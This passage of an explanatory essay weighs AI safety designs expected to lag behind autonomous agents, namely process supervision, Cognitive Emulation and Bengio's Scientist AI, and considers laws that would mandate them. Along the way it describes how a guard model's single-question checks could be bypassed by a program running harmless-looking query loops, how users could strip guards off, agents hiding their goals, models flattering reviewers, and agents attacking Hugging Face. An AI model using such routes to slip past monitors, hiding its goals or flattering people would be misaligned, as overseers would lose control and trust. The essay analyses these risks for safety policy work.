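One method he helped develop, reinforcement learning from human feedback, easily proved competitive. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Companies adopted the method because it made chatbots more useful. But an answer can please a reviewer and still be false, so the most competitive method left much of the safety problem unsolved.

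A mandate makes Christiano's test easier to pass. Suppose the best agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, the best system the law allows completes 60, and an aligned system completes 58. The law reduces the number of tasks a developer gives up by choosing the aligned system from 22 to two. But the aligned system still completes 22 fewer tasks than the agent a rival could use in a country without the law.

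### Designs that were expected to lag

Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, expected its preferred designs to face constant commercial pressure. Ought (2022) distinguished supervising a system's process, in which people check that each step is the right one, from supervising its outcomes, in which training adjusts the whole system towards whatever produces the best final result. Ought wanted to break long tasks into short ones that each make sense on their own, an approach called factored cognition. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system would search for studies, check each for relevance and bias, discard those that failed and sum up the rest. Ought credited most of these ideas to Christiano and the researcher Jon Uesato.

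Ought conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. If a chain has eight steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the chain works only 78 per cent of the time. A developer who trains all eight steps together on the final answer might reach 90 per cent, because later steps can learn to make up for earlier mistakes. But the steps then no longer match their labels. In the chain that repaired the surname fault, the list of suspect files might turn into a code that only the next stage could use, and a programmer would learn nothing from reading it.

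Ought nevertheless hoped that process supervision could be the more competitive approach for some tasks. The results of a 30-year forecast or a new government policy come too late to train a system on, so people would have to judge the reasoning instead. Ought expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided these were "a realistic option" by then. It added that future laws might help.

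Outcome-based systems have prevailed in programming because developers can test immediately whether a correction works. Ought's argument is stronger for forecasting and policy, although developers can train on questions whose answers are soon known and hope that the skill carries over. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was the kind of trouble Ought foresaw, but customers have not switched to process-based coding systems in large numbers.

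Conjecture, a London company, made an even larger concession from the start. Its founders wanted AI that reasons as people do, using understandable parts and as little opaque computation as possible. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, published in February 2023, calls this "a slower path" to AGI but a much safer one. The company was proposing something more like the chess program Deep Blue than the later AlphaZero, which a footnote compares. Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human work, while AlphaZero was in some sense simpler and far stronger.

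*An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) lists what the company would avoid, including unlimited scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes and end-to-end training. It acknowledges that the resulting systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, "and this is the point". One reader had already asked whether users would prefer such systems and, if not, whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban the alternative.

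Conjecture's founders later made both arguments. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented understandable AI as better engineering, because developers can test and repair software whose parts they understand. The essay also attacked the technology companies that had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies liable for damage above $500 million. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, went on to direct ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A law was always the more plausible route to wide use for systems meant to be weaker than their rivals.

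### Theories, probabilities and no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, proposed the most detailed recent design of this kind with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI because it would explain observations instead of acting on the world. It combines a world model, which proposes theories that could account for the data, with an inference machine, which estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

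The estimate averages over the competing theories, weighting each by how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated. Suppose one theory of the surname fault is that the apostrophe ends a database command early, and another is that some customer records are damaged. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so if the second theory takes two more bits, it starts with a quarter of the first's weight. If the first theory also makes the observed crashes three times as likely, it ends up 12 times as probable as the second, at 92 per cent against 8.

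Suppose someone asks whether a proposed correction would corrupt the shop's invoices. The chance is 0.1 per cent under the first theory and 50 per cent under the second, and the weighted average is about 3.9 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 0.1 per cent and missed the danger. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network approximates the average, and it can miss theories that nobody has thought of.

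Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals of its own to escape human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but could only report probabilities. Its training would depend on a fixed set of data, not on the effects of its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. An election forecast can change how people vote, so users could ask the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

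The design also distinguishes between a claim having been written and the claim being true. Bengio and colleagues criticize the feedback method Christiano helped develop, arguing that models tuned to human preferences tend to flatter people when they should be truthful.

The paper promises "many of the benefits" of AI from such a system and argues that scientific discovery does not need agents. Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. The paper also claims that the approach could predict as well as or better than a single large network while needing less real-world data. Its example is Go, whose rules fit on a page and let a program generate unlimited practice games.

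However, programmers supplied the rules of Go, whereas Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of the world it models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of method has generally done worse when a system has to learn its world model. Researchers have tried the proposed inference methods only on theories from particular fields, and those theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate.

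### Guarding the agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would consider each plausible reading of the safety rules, estimate the chance that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would block the correction that has a 3.9 per cent chance of corrupting the invoices, even though the correction is harmless under the more likely theory.

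Scientist AI is easier to sell as a guard for agents than as a replacement for them, because customers keep most of the agents' speed. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes "huge market potential" in safe AI. But Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the system it watches, so Scientist AI would guard poorly if it fell behind the best agents. If checking an action takes as much computing as choosing it, the guard also doubles the computing cost.

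Checking actions one at a time can let risk build up. If an agent takes 40 actions, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of harm, every action stays under a 1 per cent limit, but the chance that at least one does harm is 30 per cent. The guard would have to judge the whole task as well. Bengio and colleagues also say that more research is needed to show whether a guard could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

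In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A year later its researchers published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out a two-stage safety case. The paper first argues that training will make the predictor accurate, given certain engineering assumptions, then derives a limit on the risk the predictor poses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a mathematical framework, which is not yet a working system with measured performance.

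The money for a larger attempt came later. Nvidia donated computing in July 2026 for training and evaluating "core components" of the system, which suggests that the whole was not yet ready. In September the Canadian and German governments provided 300 million Canadian dollars (roughly 215 million US dollars), part of it for computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. At the chip prices Aguirre estimated in early 2025, the whole sum would buy about 4,300 chips, leaving nothing for salaries or electricity. Those chips would need nine months to reach his training cap of 10^27 FLOP. LawZero can afford serious experiments, but it would struggle to match each of the leading companies' models.

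### Questions asked in a loop

Scientist AI gives probabilities instead of instructions, but it is only slightly harder to turn into an agent than a chatbot is. A program could list 50 possible commands, ask the model for the probability that each would lead to a repaired shop, run the one with the highest probability and include the result in the next round of questions. A task of 40 steps would take 2,000 questions, which is a small number for a computer. The program would supply the memory and goals, so the model itself would still have neither.

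Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could withhold an answer if it or the question is too risky. This would work best where the danger is visible in a single question, such as how to make a weapon. But "Would editing this line stop the crash?" looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or a program. The guard could therefore block many harmful answers and still allow a program to run the loop.

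The result would be a Scientist AI turned into an agent with its guard in place, which Bengio and colleagues suggest would be a good starting point for building safer agents. The more serious problem is that a user with a copy of the model could remove the guard. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rely on security around the system and on the law, and they say that technical solutions alone cannot deal with these risks.

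Even Scientist AI, which was designed to be as passive as possible, would have trouble under Aguirre's tiers because someone could easily make it carry out long tasks. If it also matched human experts over a wide range of subjects, it could be in the same tier as the agents it was meant to replace, unless LawZero limited how customers asked it questions.

### Competition, regulation or both

LawZero relies on both coordination and safe designs. Bengio and colleagues call global coordination the only solution to races between companies and between countries. They hope that safe ways of obtaining many of AI's benefits would make coordination easier, since countries would have less to give up. On this view, a safe design needs to be good enough that voters and governments are willing to forbid the alternative, even if it doesn't win in the market.

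Bengio has since placed more emphasis on restraint. In an October 2026 open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that in November he called for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI. A general halt would help LawZero catch up, though he justifies it by the danger of the systems.

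### Four premises

The plan that combines a safe design with a mandate rests on four premises:

1. The design is safe.
2. It lags behind the best agents.
3. A law makes up for the lag by binding the developers who matter.
4. The law lasts until the danger has passed or someone has found a safe way to build agents.

The second premise is the reason for the third, because the plan could succeed without a law if the design turned out to be competitive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the design has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and a 20 per cent chance of competing on its own. Suppose also that an effective law has a 30 per cent chance of passing and, if passed, a 50 per cent chance of lasting long enough. The plan then has a 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent, chance of succeeding through competition. It has a 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 8.4 per cent, chance of succeeding through the law when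 the design does not compete.

| Chance that the safe design competes | Success by competing | Success through the law | Total | Share of successes that need the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 5.3% | 40% | 13% |
| 20% | 14% | 8.4% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 10% | 13% | 74% |

As the gap widens, the total falls and the law accounts for a larger share of it. In the top row, raising the chance that the design is safe from 70 to 90 per cent adds about 12 points to the total, while doubling the chance of a law adds five. In the bottom row, the same changes add four and ten points respectively. A researcher who thinks the bottom row describes the world therefore has a good reason to work with legislators.

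The arithmetic wrongly treats the chances as independent. A narrower competitive gap makes a law easier to accept. If better research raised the chance of a law from 30 to 45 per cent but still left the design unable to compete, the total in the bottom row would rise from 13 to 18 per cent. A government might also pass the law because it wrongly believed the first premise. The safety case for Scientist AI depends on assumptions that researchers have yet to test on a large system.

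### Research for an inspector

Researchers who expect safe designs to compete in the market try to narrow the gap between those designs and autonomous agents. Under a mandate, researchers also need to help inspectors verify a design and make it hard to convert into an agent.

The older agendas are more useful for legal regulation than they were in the market. Conjecture wanted developers to keep track of every place where a system relied on computation that nobody understood. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which requires programmers to label code that gives up certain safety guarantees. An inspector could start with the labelled parts. Leahy and Alfour make a similar point about responsibility. If a programmer writes a line that reduces the reach of posts by an ethnic minority, a court can find the line and the person who wrote it, but if a neural network learned to do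 the same, the company can blame the algorithm.

Ought's designs would need a sharper line between components with a clear role and components without one before an inspector could use them. Ought admitted that its hope of keeping systems process-based assumed "a fairly bright line" between the two. Research that made the line measurable would be useful to a regulator even if it didn't improve the systems' answers. For example, inspectors could replace one component with another that does the same stated job. If the system then failed, the original component had probably been doing something its description left out.

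The difficulty of conversion enters the compliance condition directly. If turning a lawful tool into an agent costs C, a rule deters when

p × F + C > G

If conversion were free, only a fine above $50 million would deter the small firm that gained $50,000 a year from a home-made agent. If conversion cost $60,000 a year, the firm would have no reason to break the rule, even without a fine.

However, it is hard to keep tool-like models difficult to convert into agents. Once one person publishes a working method, everyone else can copy it. Mehta and colleagues needed only 1,700 tasks to make an open model a better agent, so a company that can afford further training could probably undo a lot of design work. The most useful research might therefore be on models that lack the relevant abilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest training narrow systems from a general one, so that each covers only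 its own field of science. A chemistry predictor that has never learned to program is much harder to adapt for hacking than a general model that merely refuses to hack.

Before a design goes on sale, researchers could also measure how hard it is to turn into an agent. A team would get the certified tool, a fixed budget and a month to build the best agent it could. A court could reasonably call the design passive if that agent managed only ten-minute tasks, but not if it managed ten-hour tasks.

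### When the law lapses

A mandate could end if a new Congress repealed it, a court struck it down or a treaty collapsed. Its supporters can answer that even a temporary law would give safety researchers time. Conjecture meant to use its bounded systems to solve the hard problems of alignment before anyone deployed AGI, and Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help establish whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. These projects need years of work, and a few years without strong agents might be enough.

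The objection is that the models may keep improving during those years. Suppose a law that limits only autonomy takes effect when agents can manage 16-hour tasks, and lasts 28 months. If the underlying models improve fast enough to double agents' time horizon every seven months, they could support 256-hour tasks by the end. Without the law, agents would have reached that level in four doublings, with seven months for companies and regulators to adjust to each. When the law lapses, the whole improvement arrives in the weeks or months developers need to turn their models into agents, and every company has a reason to be first.

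People would also have less experience with agents. The attack on Hugging Face taught investigators how agents behave together while the damage was still small, and a country that had prevented such agents would have missed that lesson. But the mandate leaves people worse off when it ends only if they would have learned more from 28 months of living with agents than from 28 months of research without them. This is hard to predict, and it probably depends on how many people do the research and whether the leading companies, which have the best models, take part.

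The jump in capability when the mandate lapses is smaller if the law also slows the development of the models. At half the speed, the same 28 months would allow two doublings instead of four, and the lapse would release agents capable of 64-hour tasks, so a compute cap is a useful addition to a rule on autonomy. Lawmakers could also end the mandate gradually, allowing 32-hour tasks first and waiting some months before each further doubling, while licensed laboratories kept testing stronger agents under supervision. A gradual ending helps only if the mandate ends as planned, because a hostile Congress could repeal the timetable along with the rest of the law.

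Researchers can prepare for an early repeal by producing useful results along the way. Bengio and colleagues call their version of this "anytime preparedness". They would first adapt existing language models as guardrails while working on the full Scientist AI in parallel, so that some protection is ready whenever dangerous agents appear. These guardrails would be less reliable than the full system, but they would not depend on the law staying in force.
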